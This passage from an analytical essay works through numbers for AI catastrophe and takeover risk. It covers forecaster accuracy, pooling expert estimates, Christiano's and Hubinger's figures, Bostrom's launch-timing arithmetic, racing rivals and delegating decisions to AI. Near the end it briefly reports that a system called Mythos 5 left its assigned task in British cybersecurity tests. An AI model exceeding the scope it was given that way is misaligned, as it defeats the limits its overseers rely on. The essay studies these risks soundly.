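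A simplified version of the scoring shows how much calibration counts. Two experts each give 90% ranges for ten quantities, so a well-calibrated expert should capture about nine of the true values. The first expert captures only five, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about 0.16% of the time. The second captures nine, and a well-calibrated expert would do no better than that 65% of the time. If these probabilities are used as calibration scores, the second expert's score is about 400 times the first's, and the first could hardly make up the difference by giving narrower ranges.

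The table applies different weights to the estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

| Weight on the 20% estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |

No test question can be about extinction itself. Questions about AI's benchmark scores are easy to write and resolve quickly, but they test judgement about AI's future capabilities, which is only part of the dispute. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most over whether people would contain the damage. Better test questions would therefore cover how long developers take to notice that a model has misbehaved, how often they then withdraw it, and how soon governments pass rules in response to an accident.

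### What the tournament forecasters got right

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gave three reasons for trusting superforecasters over subject experts on catastrophic risk. People with low estimates of catastrophe had been better at predicting what others would forecast, people with high estimates showed signs of a general pessimism, and the evidence on track records, which the essay called scant, favoured superforecasters. In one survey about the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years later, superforecasters were better than academics at picking the range each effect would fall into.

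The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked forecasts from its 2022 tournament. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. They concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the record gives no general reason to prefer superforecasters.

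Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. A summary on Longterm Wiki, written by a language model, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that happened, and experts gave 24.6%. These averages favour the experts, but they leave out the outcomes that did not happen, so a forecaster who gave 100% to every possible advance would score perfectly even if most of those advances never happened.

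The AI results also have a limited effect on the estimate of extinction. The median expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.4%. The arithmetic mean with equal weights is 1.7%, and giving the experts all the weight would raise it only to 3%. If the AI results are treated as one event, to which the experts gave 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did, the experts' weight rises from 50% to 72% and the pooled estimate to 2.3%. Treating the results as five independent events would raise the experts' weight to 99%, but most of the errors probably share one cause, which is that AI improved faster than expected.

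The record is more useful for correcting each forecaster's own estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superforecaster in 2022 gave fast progress a 10% chance, and put the risk of extinction at 2% if progress was fast and 0.2% if it wasn't. Her overall estimate was 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.38%. Once she learns that progress has been fast, she has to raise it to 2%, about five times as high, to be consistent with her own beliefs. She doesn't need to defer to anyone else to make this correction.

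None of this tests whether she was right about the 2%. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that tournament questions are specific, have deadlines and resolve clearly, unlike most problems decision-makers face. It adds that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, selected for doing well on such questions. Skill at judging whether a country will enter a recession next year may carry over to forecasting AI benchmarks next year, but we can mostly only guess whether it carries over to an event with no precedent and a deadline in 2100.

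### What one expert's figure is worth

The public is more likely to see one person's estimate than a pooled one. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at "&gt;10%". This is a lower limit, since somebody who believes 11% and somebody who believes 60% could both write it. An analyst who enters it in an average as 10% is treating that limit as a point estimate. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) disputes the danger but reports Hubinger's event and period correctly.

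Paul Christiano's estimates have fared worse in the press, partly because he has given several. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three in a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes at length. A week later he appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), and stressed that he spoke as a private citizen.

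| Source | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| Statement, September | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Lecture, November | AI takeover | Three years | AI develops as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, November | AI takeover | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
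| Podcast, November | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed, without precautions that slow them much | "Significantly more than" 10% |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals run the world and nobody can stop them. He thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but a takeover that left most people alive would still count. His event is therefore much broader than Hubinger's, and his 10% for one year doesn't contradict Hubinger's figure for ten years.

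The accounts differ in how much of this detail they keep. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, separates the podcast from the lecture, and Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely…*, reports the coin flip with its condition and three-year period. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) changes the condition to a lack of proactive steps by the labs, but a company could take such steps and still build as fast as it can. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, gives the period for the coin flip as "the next year or so". He also credits Christiano with a 20% estimate that AI will kill, enslave or otherwise badly disrupt people within a year. Dellinger, whom he cites for the lecture, attributes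 that estimate to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano telling his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This claim made most of the headlines, but it gives no probability. An AI accident with a 25% chance would be the most likely cause if no other cause had more than a 24% chance.

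His one-year estimate did not necessarily rise from 4% in September to 10% in November. By ratio, 4% is already "more like" 10% than 1%, since it is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He probably did become more worried, since Constantin reports that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. The three-year figures could also be compatible. If he gave full-speed development a 20% chance, with a 50% risk, then a total of 15% would leave a risk of about 6% in all other cases. He told the Toronto audience that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. That suggests more than 6%, although a 6% risk of losing control of the world might count as exceptionally high.

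His statements are consistent in one respect, though they could still be wrong. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and according to Patel he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping it under control. Multiplying a third by a half gives about 17%, which agrees with "significantly more than" 10%.

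Hubinger's and Christiano's figures deserve some weight because both have spent years on the problem and work closely enough with leading developers to know things that outsiders don't. Christiano's carries some extra weight because he used to be among the more hopeful. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that the technology would arrive gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning from someone with that history is more informative than another from someone who has always been alarmed. He was never complacent, though. In an earlier post summarised by Longterm Wiki, he put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

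On the other side, Dellinger notes that some researchers who give warnings work for nonprofits that need donations, and urgency helps raise money. Selective coverage is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. About one in 20 researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more, so a journalist could interview dozens of them without meeting anyone near the median of 5%. A reader who sees only the estimates that make news should assume they come from the high end of the range, and ask what the expert knows that could justify departing from other researchers' estimates.

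### The charge of false precision

Shendruk, who dismissed Hubinger's figure as a hunch, objects to assigning any probability to extinction by AI. Rain forecasts use physics and long records, and the estimated risk of dying in a plane crash is based on a century of data, but nobody has measured anything that yields a probability for AI extinction. She argues that pooling estimates doesn't help, because it combines many baseless numbers into one, and that an expert's reputation takes the place of a method. She quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

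Some of the people who give these probabilities also doubt their precision. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Christiano describes his figures as a way of stating his beliefs and says he has no model that produces "precise or stable estimates".

The usual reply is that a decision-maker who refuses to name a number still acts on one, because releasing a system implies that the risk is below some threshold, such as 5%, and holding it back implies that the risk is above it. If the number is left unstated, nobody can criticize it. Shendruk's own advice to worry less about extinction and more about the harms AI does today makes sense only if the risk of extinction is fairly small.

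This reply is sound, but its supporters sometimes overstate what it proves. The decision to release reveals only a belief that the risk is below 5%, and that belief is consistent with an estimate of 4% or 0.001%. So the objection is still a good reason not to report a pooled risk as 10.1%, where the last digit means nothing, or treat one person's 10% and another's 12% as a disagreement. But people can still ask whether the risk is above or below a threshold, and anyone deciding whether to release has to answer that question.

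Shendruk overstates two points. She writes that religious predictions of the end have been wrong every time, but if one had been right, nobody would have survived to count it. Her case against pooling estimates is also too strong, since The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap reports that combining several people's forecasts improved accuracy in tournaments. Pooling helps when individual errors partly cancel. If everyone has misjudged AI in the same direction, she is right that an average will be no better than the individual estimates.

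### Keeping a range

A decision-maker can also keep a range of probabilities, such as 0.12% to 20%, instead of averaging the estimates. Philosophers and statisticians call this imprecise probability. The range shows that the evidence doesn't single out one credence, which an average of 10.1% hides.

To see what such a range implies for a choice, suppose the two figures were credences that one particular system would cause a catastrophe. Releasing it brings a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 19 if there is a catastrophe, and holding it back brings 0. If the risk is *p*, the expected value of releasing is

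(1 − *p*) − 19*p* = 1 − 20*p*,

which is positive when *p* is below 5%. It comes to about 0.98 at the bottom of the range and −3 at the top.

| Decision rule | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Choose an option only if it is better at every probability in the range | None |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the better worst case | Hold back (0 against −3) |
| Minimax regret | Choose the option that could fall least far short of the better one | Hold back (0.98 against 3) |
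| Weighted extremes | Average the best and worst cases, using a chosen weight | Release only if the worst case gets less than about 25% of the weight |

Unanimity is the rule most faithful to the range, but it may give no verdict. When it gives none, the outcome in practice depends on the default. Developers can go ahead if they may release anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous, but they have to wait if they need permission first.

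Maximin always gives an answer, but that answer depends only on the most pessimistic estimate in the range. Adding one adviser who puts the risk at 99.99% would block almost anything, so people would end up arguing about who counts as a reasonable adviser. Weighting the two extremes avoids this only by reducing the range to a single credence again. Equal weights give exactly the same result as the arithmetic mean of 10.1%, and any other weights correspond to some other credence.

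A range can still show how much evidence would settle the matter for everyone, which an average can't. In this example, a test that catches 79% of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one would be enough. If the system passed, the highest credence in the range would fall from 20% to just under 5%, and every adviser would then favour release. If the test flagged the system, every adviser would oppose release. Both sides therefore have a reason to pay for the test, though they would first have to agree on its catch rate.

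### Norms for the evidence behind the estimates

Ranges are wide partly because no one has checked most of the evidence on alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research that makes claims about safety, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. One principle is independent verification. Another is that researchers should keep a structured record of their uncertainties and quantify the remaining risk.

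Navaie deliberately sets no limit on acceptable risk. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they have accident statistics, well-understood types of failure and conditions that change little from year to year. Alignment researchers have none of these. Navaie instead asks for stronger evidence for a claim when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. He says that following the code would not certify any system as safe.

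In a pilot study, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or the remaining risk, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Finding none in so small a sample is consistent with up to about 28% of the field having such checks. Navaie was also the only scorer, and low scores favor his proposal. A larger study with a second scorer is under way.

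Those results matter for pooling expert opinion because if experts rely on the same unchecked findings, one mistaken paper can shift all their estimates together, and neither averaging nor a wider survey will remove the error. In a separate audit of eight papers, scorers applied Navaie's scheme consistently, with agreement of 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but nobody has yet shown that papers with high scores under the scheme are right more often.

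## What 90% or 99% would mean for a decision to deploy

Better evidence can make an estimated probability of success more trustworthy, but a decision-maker also has to know whether that probability is high enough to justify deployment. This depends on the alternative. A patient who will otherwise die within months would welcome a treatment with a 90% chance of survival, but few people would board an airliner with the same odds when they could safely stay home.

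### The break-even credence

Let *W* be the value of a successful deployment, *L* the value of a catastrophe and *N* the value of not deploying. With a credence of *p* in success, deploying has an expected value of *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Setting this equal to *N* and solving for *p* gives the break-even credence, at which deploying and not deploying are equally good:

*p*∗ = (*N* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

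In the earlier example, with a gain of 1, a loss of 19 and a payoff of 0 for holding back, the break-even credence is 19/20, or 95%. This is equivalent to the 5% limit on risk found there.

The break-even credence is high when not deploying is almost as good as deploying successfully. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, and a new system would add one year to everyone's life. The break-even credence is then 40/41, or 97.6%, so 90% is too low and 99% is enough. If the system would add only three months, the break-even credence is 99.4%, and 99% is too low. A 1% chance of immediate death shortens the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about five months, and few products would benefit everyone on Earth enough to make up for that.

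### Superintelligence now or never

Superintelligence might add far more than a few months to people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching it immediately with never launching it, and counts only the remaining years of people alive today. He puts their average remaining life expectancy without it at 40 years, because people live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that if superintelligence cured ageing, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

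If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%. The break-even credence in success is only 40/1,400, or 2.9%. A 90% chance of success would give a life expectancy of 1,260 years, and a 99% chance would give 1,386.

Bostrom also accounts for a better quality of life after success. The LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the highest extinction risk at which launching still increases people's expected quality-adjusted life years.

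| Quality of life after success | Highest risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Even if success adds only 20 years and improves nothing else, the break-even credence is 67%, so 90% is still more than enough. Bostrom concludes that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

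This arithmetic treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40 years, but many people would disagree. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. In his later models, each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. Applying the same adjustment to the simple comparison raises the break-even credence only from 2.9% to about 7%. The break-even credence is much higher, at 40/50 or 80%, for someone who sees no value in living more than another 50 years. Bostrom considers the view that a life is "full" at around 70 and rejects it, because people may tire of old age mainly through illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

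The break-even credence also depends on how many years a person has left. If success adds 20 years, it is 20% for someone with five years left and 78% for someone with 70 years left. A launch with a 60% chance of success would therefore raise the first person's life expectancy and lower the second's.

### Now or later

The low break-even credence depends on comparing launching now with never launching. Developers can usually wait, test the system further and deploy it later, in which case *N* is the value of deploying later.

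Suppose success is worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and that waiting would raise the chance of success to 99% but carry a 2% chance of some other disaster in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97, so the break-even credence for deploying now is about 97%. A developer who is 90% confident of success should wait, and one who is already 99% confident should deploy.

With the same assumptions about the benefits of superintelligence, deploying at a 90% chance of success gives a life expectancy of 1,260 years by Bostrom's measure, while waiting gives about 1,358. A 10% risk is well worth taking if the alternative is never deploying, but not if a safer launch is available soon. Bostrom's more detailed models, which solve for the best launch date, account for the option of waiting.

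The value of waiting depends on how much further work would improve the chance of success. If the chance would rise from 90% to only 91%, waiting would be worth 0.98 × 0.91, or about 0.89, compared with 0.90 for deploying now, so the developer should deploy. People who disagree about whether 90% is enough may therefore be disagreeing about how much safety researchers could achieve with more time.

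### A 1% risk in expected deaths

Percentages can make the stakes look small. For a population of 8.2 billion, a 1% risk of extinction is 82 million expected deaths and a 10% risk is 820 million. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so the expected deaths from a 1% risk equal about 1.3 years of deaths from all causes, and those from a 10% risk about 13 years. If the catastrophe would instead kill a tenth of humanity, a 1% risk is 8.2 million expected deaths, or about seven weeks of deaths from all causes.

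This comparison supports haste only if deployment would stop ordinary deaths almost at once. In that case, a 16-month delay would lead to as many deaths as a 1% risk. A system that prevented a tenth of ordinary deaths would need more than 13 years to save 82 million people. If it prevented none, those deaths would happen either way and be irrelevant to the decision.

Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. If people lose 15 years on average in an ordinary death and would lose 40 in an extinction, the 1% risk equals about three and a half years of ordinary deaths in expected years of life lost. But if success would let everyone live for centuries, an 80-year-old who dies just before the launch loses about as much life as a child would, and the original figure of 1.3 years is more accurate.

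The largest omission is that ordinary deaths leave other people alive. The 62 million people who die each year leave behind families, countries and languages, and children are born to replace them. Extinction would end all of this. Anyone who cares about any of it should regard a 1% risk of extinction as worse than 82 million separate deaths.

### What Bostrom's critics think he leaves out

The mathematician Olle Häggström is dismayed that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, now analyses the question only for existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being and not what people want. He argues that people wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He adds that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, which is a separate limit on what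 a developer may do.

Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in a LessWrong reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years misses this. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel. This is a fair answer about family members who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which no opposite wish balances. Bostrom accepts that such a wish belongs in the full analysis and says he left it for future work.

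A third objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also mean the expected *fraction* of humanity that dies. A critic on LessWrong imagines a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 0.03 × 1,400 = 42, so the deal is an improvement by Bostrom's simple measure, but almost everyone would find it monstrous. The critic argues that a 97% chance that everybody dies seems even worse, because the deal's survivors could at least have descendants.

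Bostrom replies that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple comparison shows only when life expectancy rises, and it ignores how evenly people share the benefits. He also thinks killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery that gave everyone equal chances would still produce very unequal outcomes.

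The first reply is right, so nobody should quote 97% as a safe limit. The appeal to equality is weak, since it would be odd to prefer that everyone dies because that outcome is more equal. The distinction between killing people and exposing them to a risk matters more, and it limits what the critic's argument can prove. A vaccine that saves thousands of people and kills one through a rare reaction may be worth giving, even though doctors may not kill a chosen person to save thousands. If exposing people to a risk were treated as equivalent to knowingly sacrificing someone, nearly every public project would look monstrous. Still, a developer who launches a system with a 97% chance of killing everyone is doing much more than allowing progress to continue.

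Other replies on LessWrong dispute the values of *L* and *N*. One commenter argues that a near miss at alignment could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, which could be worse than death. If every failure were as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, *L* would be −1,400 and the break-even credence would rise from 2.9% to 51%. Bostrom, however, notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If people could expect to live at least 40 more years even after a failure, launching would not lower life expectancy at any credence.

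Several commenters also think people could live much longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or by freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a slower pace, but he thinks that freezing faces large social obstacles and that research on ageing has been slow. If these methods gave people an average of 700 years, the break-even credence would be 50%.

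### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may exist later, and under the same assumptions it can require near certainty that alignment will succeed before deployment.

Suppose that, unless AI destroys it, humanity will continue for *K* years after the present generation with a steady population of 8.2 billion. Future people will then live a total of *K* years for each person alive today. If their years count as much as those of people alive today, *N* becomes 40 + *K* and *W* becomes 1,400 + *K*, while extinction is still worth 0. The break-even credence is then (40 + *K*) / (1,400 + *K*).

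| Years of future generations counted (*K*) | Break-even credence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 12,200 | 90% |
| 134,600 | 99% |
| 1 million | 99.86% |

The change holds even if future people count for much less than living ones. Someone who expects humanity to last another million years, and gives each future person 1% of the weight of a living one, has a break-even credence of 88%, and so would reject nearly all the risks that Bostrom's simple comparison would allow.

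An impersonal view doesn't always favour caution, however. The table assumes that humanity would survive without superintelligence and that success wouldn't benefit later generations. If there were a 20% chance of extinction from other causes, and a successful superintelligence would remove it, someone who cares mainly about the far future would break even at a credence of about 80%. But such a person loses little by waiting a few decades, so she would usually compare deploying now with deploying later. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

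Which view should guide a government depends partly on what citizens want. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, points to climate policy and nuclear waste rules designed for decades or centuries ahead. Another commenter replies that birth rates are falling and emissions are still rising, and cites a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible future people. He may be right, but governments can also take positions in between, and the table shows that even weak concern for future people makes a large difference.

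Habryka also argues that, by the person-affecting calculation, earlier generations should have staked everything on remote chances of immortality. For a prize of 1,400 years, they should have accepted any chance above 2.9%, and a large enough prize would have justified any chance, however small. Bostrom replies to such criticism that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics and that it may be one part of a more complicated position. Häggström calls this deniability, because he expects readers to conclude that the world should hurry anyway. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy, but he also sums it up with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should move quickly towards the technology and pause near the end.

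### Ten deployments at 99%

Developers release new systems every few months, so they will apply any standard for deployment many times. If each deployment has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that ten all succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. For 69 deployments, it is about 50%. If the chance of success is 90% each time, the chance that all succeed falls below half by the seventh deployment. To be 99% confident that ten deployments will all succeed, a developer would need 99.9% confidence in each one.

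These figures change if the deployments share a cause of failure, as repeated uses of one model do. If the 1% chance of failure comes entirely from a possible flaw in a shared training method, the chance that all ten succeed can still be 99%. In a mixed case, there might be a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw and a further 0.5% chance that each system fails independently. Each system would have about a 99% chance of succeeding, but the chance of all succeeding would be 95% for ten systems and 70% for 69.

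A series of deployments can be worthwhile despite its total risk, because the benefits add up too. If each deployment is worth its own risk, given everything that came before, then so is the whole series. But a fixed rule of approving any system with a 99% chance of success, regardless of its benefits, would allow a 69th system that made slightly better videos as well as a first that cured cancer.

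### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Diminishing benefits are central to the work of Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses how many years to run it. If it runs for *T* years, income is multiplied by e^(0.1*T*) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01*T*).

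Jones compares the gain and the loss from running the AI for one more year. People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1% chance of extinction is about as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, which makes running it worthwhile. At a 2% annual risk, the equivalent loss would be 12%, which exceeds the gain, and society should never switch it on.

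As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and at some point the 1% risk outweighs the benefit of 10% growth. That point depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being when the curvature is 1, but when it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before and well-being has an upper limit.

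| Curvature of utility | Best number of years to run the AI | Income multiplies by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The acceptable chance of extinction from the same AI can be one in three or one in fifty, depending on one number about human preferences. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks, so the table is useful for comparing its rows but not for estimating the real limit.

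His utility functions also give break-even credences for a single gamble. On a scale where death is 0, a person's well-being is 6 at today's average American income. With a curvature of 2, well-being could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. A gamble for unlimited wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death, so the break-even credence is 86%. With a curvature of 3, the maximum is 6.5 and the break-even credence is 92%. A 90% chance of success would justify the gamble in the first case but not in the second, while 99% would be enough in both.

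Bostrom reaches much higher limits mainly because he considers longer lives, not greater wealth. More money adds little to the lives of people who are already rich, but a longer life gives them more time to enjoy everything else. Jones similarly finds that if AI also reduces mortality, people may reasonably accept large existential risks even when extra wealth means little to them. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI would cure ageing, which is far less certain than whether it would make people richer.

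Jones's simple model assumes that the economy stops growing without the AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which makes not running the AI more attractive. In the case that changes most, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The change is smaller where the AI brings very rapid growth.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about these gambles. With a curvature of 2 and an annual risk of 2%, an average American should refuse to run the AI at all. Someone with half the average American income values a year of life at only 2.5 times her annual consumption. The risk is as bad for her as losing 5% of her consumption, and growth raises her consumption by 10%, so she should accept. An AI catastrophe would kill both of them, but no single break-even credence is right for both.

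### When somebody else will deploy anyway

A developer may think that holding back won't keep the world safe, because a rival will release a more dangerous system. The absolute risk is the chance of catastrophe if the developer deploys. The marginal risk is the difference between that chance and the chance of catastrophe if it holds back.

Suppose a developer's system has a 90% chance of success and a rival's has an 80% chance. The rival will deploy if, and only if, the developer holds back. Deploying then lowers the risk of failure from 20% to 10%. The break-even credence is 80%, so the developer should deploy, even though 90% would be far too low if everyone could wait.

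This argument works only if the developer's system replaces the rival's. If both deploy and the risks are independent, the chance that both systems succeed is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which is lower than the 80% if the developer had stayed out. Deploying could still be worthwhile if the developer's system protected people against the rival's, but the developer would need evidence for that.

The developer must also be fairly sure what the rival will do. Suppose that if both wait, the chance of eventual success is 97%, as in the earlier example. If the rival has a probability *r* of going ahead when the developer holds back, then holding back gives a chance of success of

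0.80*r* + 0.97(1 − *r*).

This is below 90% only if *r* is above about 41%, so a developer who thinks the rival has a one-in-three chance of going ahead should wait.

Every company can reason this way, and each is likely to think its own system is safer. If two companies each believe that their own system has a 90% chance of success and their rival's has 80%, at least one of them is wrong. Both may then hurry to deploy when an agreement to wait would have given a 97% chance. Governments that can restrain all the companies should therefore compare the absolute risk with what a joint delay could achieve. A single company has more reason to consider the marginal risk, but it should publish both figures, because deploying a system can reduce the overall risk even if that system has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

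A company that is ahead also has some time before the argument applies. Bostrom describes how a leading developer could use its lead to pause for extra precautions and still deploy first. This pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. He thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead, so the pause might be short.

### Delegating some decisions but not all

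People can deploy a system without trusting it with everything. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI decide for her if she is unsure of its beliefs and values. They prove that being willing to hand over every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

More exactly, whenever she would prefer one action to another after learning what the AI believes and values, the AI must have the same preference. Otherwise, she could face a choice between just two actions that they rank differently, and the AI would choose the one she thinks worse. Even if their values are identical, she has to trust its judgement completely. For example, if she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least 10, she must expect it to be at least 10 too.

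Limited delegation requires much less. In one of their examples, a person has to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her adviser is far too cautious, saying 60% when it will certainly rain and 40% when it certainly won't. She should still let the adviser decide, whatever the ticket costs, because the adviser never does worse than she would alone. This holds even though they will sometimes disagree. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the adviser says 60%, she can infer that it will rain and would want to buy the ticket, but the adviser would not.

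In another of their examples, better information doesn't make up for distorted values. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own, she does best by always opening it, for an average of 2. Bob knows one amount that is not in the box, so if he shared Alice's goals, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But he is equally likely to overvalue opening the box by 4 or undervalue it by 3, so letting him decide gives her an average of 1.92, and she should decide for herself.

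Now suppose Alice doesn't know whether Bob shares her goals or has the distorted ones. With *W* = 2.33, *L* = 1.92 and *N* = 2, her break-even credence is only 20%, because a misaligned Bob can hardly hurt her in this game. If a bad decision could make her lose everything she owned, she would need to be almost certain that Bob shared her goals.

A developer with 90% confidence in a system could therefore reasonably use it for some tasks and not for others. Suppose success at a task is worth 10 and leaving it to people is worth 0. If the worst outcome is a loss of 50, the break-even credence is 83%, so 90% is enough. If the worst outcome is a loss of 1,000, the break-even credence is 99.01%, so even 99% is slightly too low.

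Restricting the task helps only if it limits the damage the system can do. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of actions and situations open to an AI its *reach*, and a more capable system may have a greater reach than its user intended. If a system can leave its assigned task, as Mythos 5 did in the British cybersecurity tests, the developer has to base its decision on the worst outcome the system could cause anywhere, and therefore needs correspondingly more confidence.

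The theorem assumes that the person and the AI have consistent beliefs and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Neither people nor neural networks always do this. Herrmann and colleagues argue that systems that fall short of these assumptions would be even harder to trust with everything. They also suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing the results, but note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

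## When waiting is worth its cost

A developer that holds a system back today can usually release it later, so the choice is often when to deploy rather than whether to. How long to wait depends on how quickly the risk of deploying is falling and how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

### A rule for when to launch

Let *h* be the background hazard, the chance per year that something else ruins the outcome before the launch. Let *r*(*t*) be the launch risk, the chance that launching at time *t* causes a catastrophe. The chance of reaching a good outcome is then

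e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*)).

The first factor is the chance of getting as far as the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Each further year of waiting shrinks the first by a proportion *h*. It raises the second by a proportion −*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)), where −*r*′(*t*) is the speed at which the launch risk is falling. Waiting therefore pays as long as

−*r*′(*t*) / (1 − *r*(*t*)) > *h*.

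Suppose safety research reduces the launch risk at a continuous rate of 20% a year, or about 18% over a full year. When the risk is 20%, it is falling by 4 percentage points a year. That is a 5% relative increase in the 80% chance of success, so waiting is worthwhile if the hazard is 2.5% a year. Once the risk has fallen to 11%, another year raises the chance of success by only about 2.5% in relative terms, which just offsets the hazard, so there is nothing more to gain by waiting. In general, if the risk falls at a rate *k* and the hazard is *h*, the time to launch is when the risk reaches *h* / (*h* + *k*).

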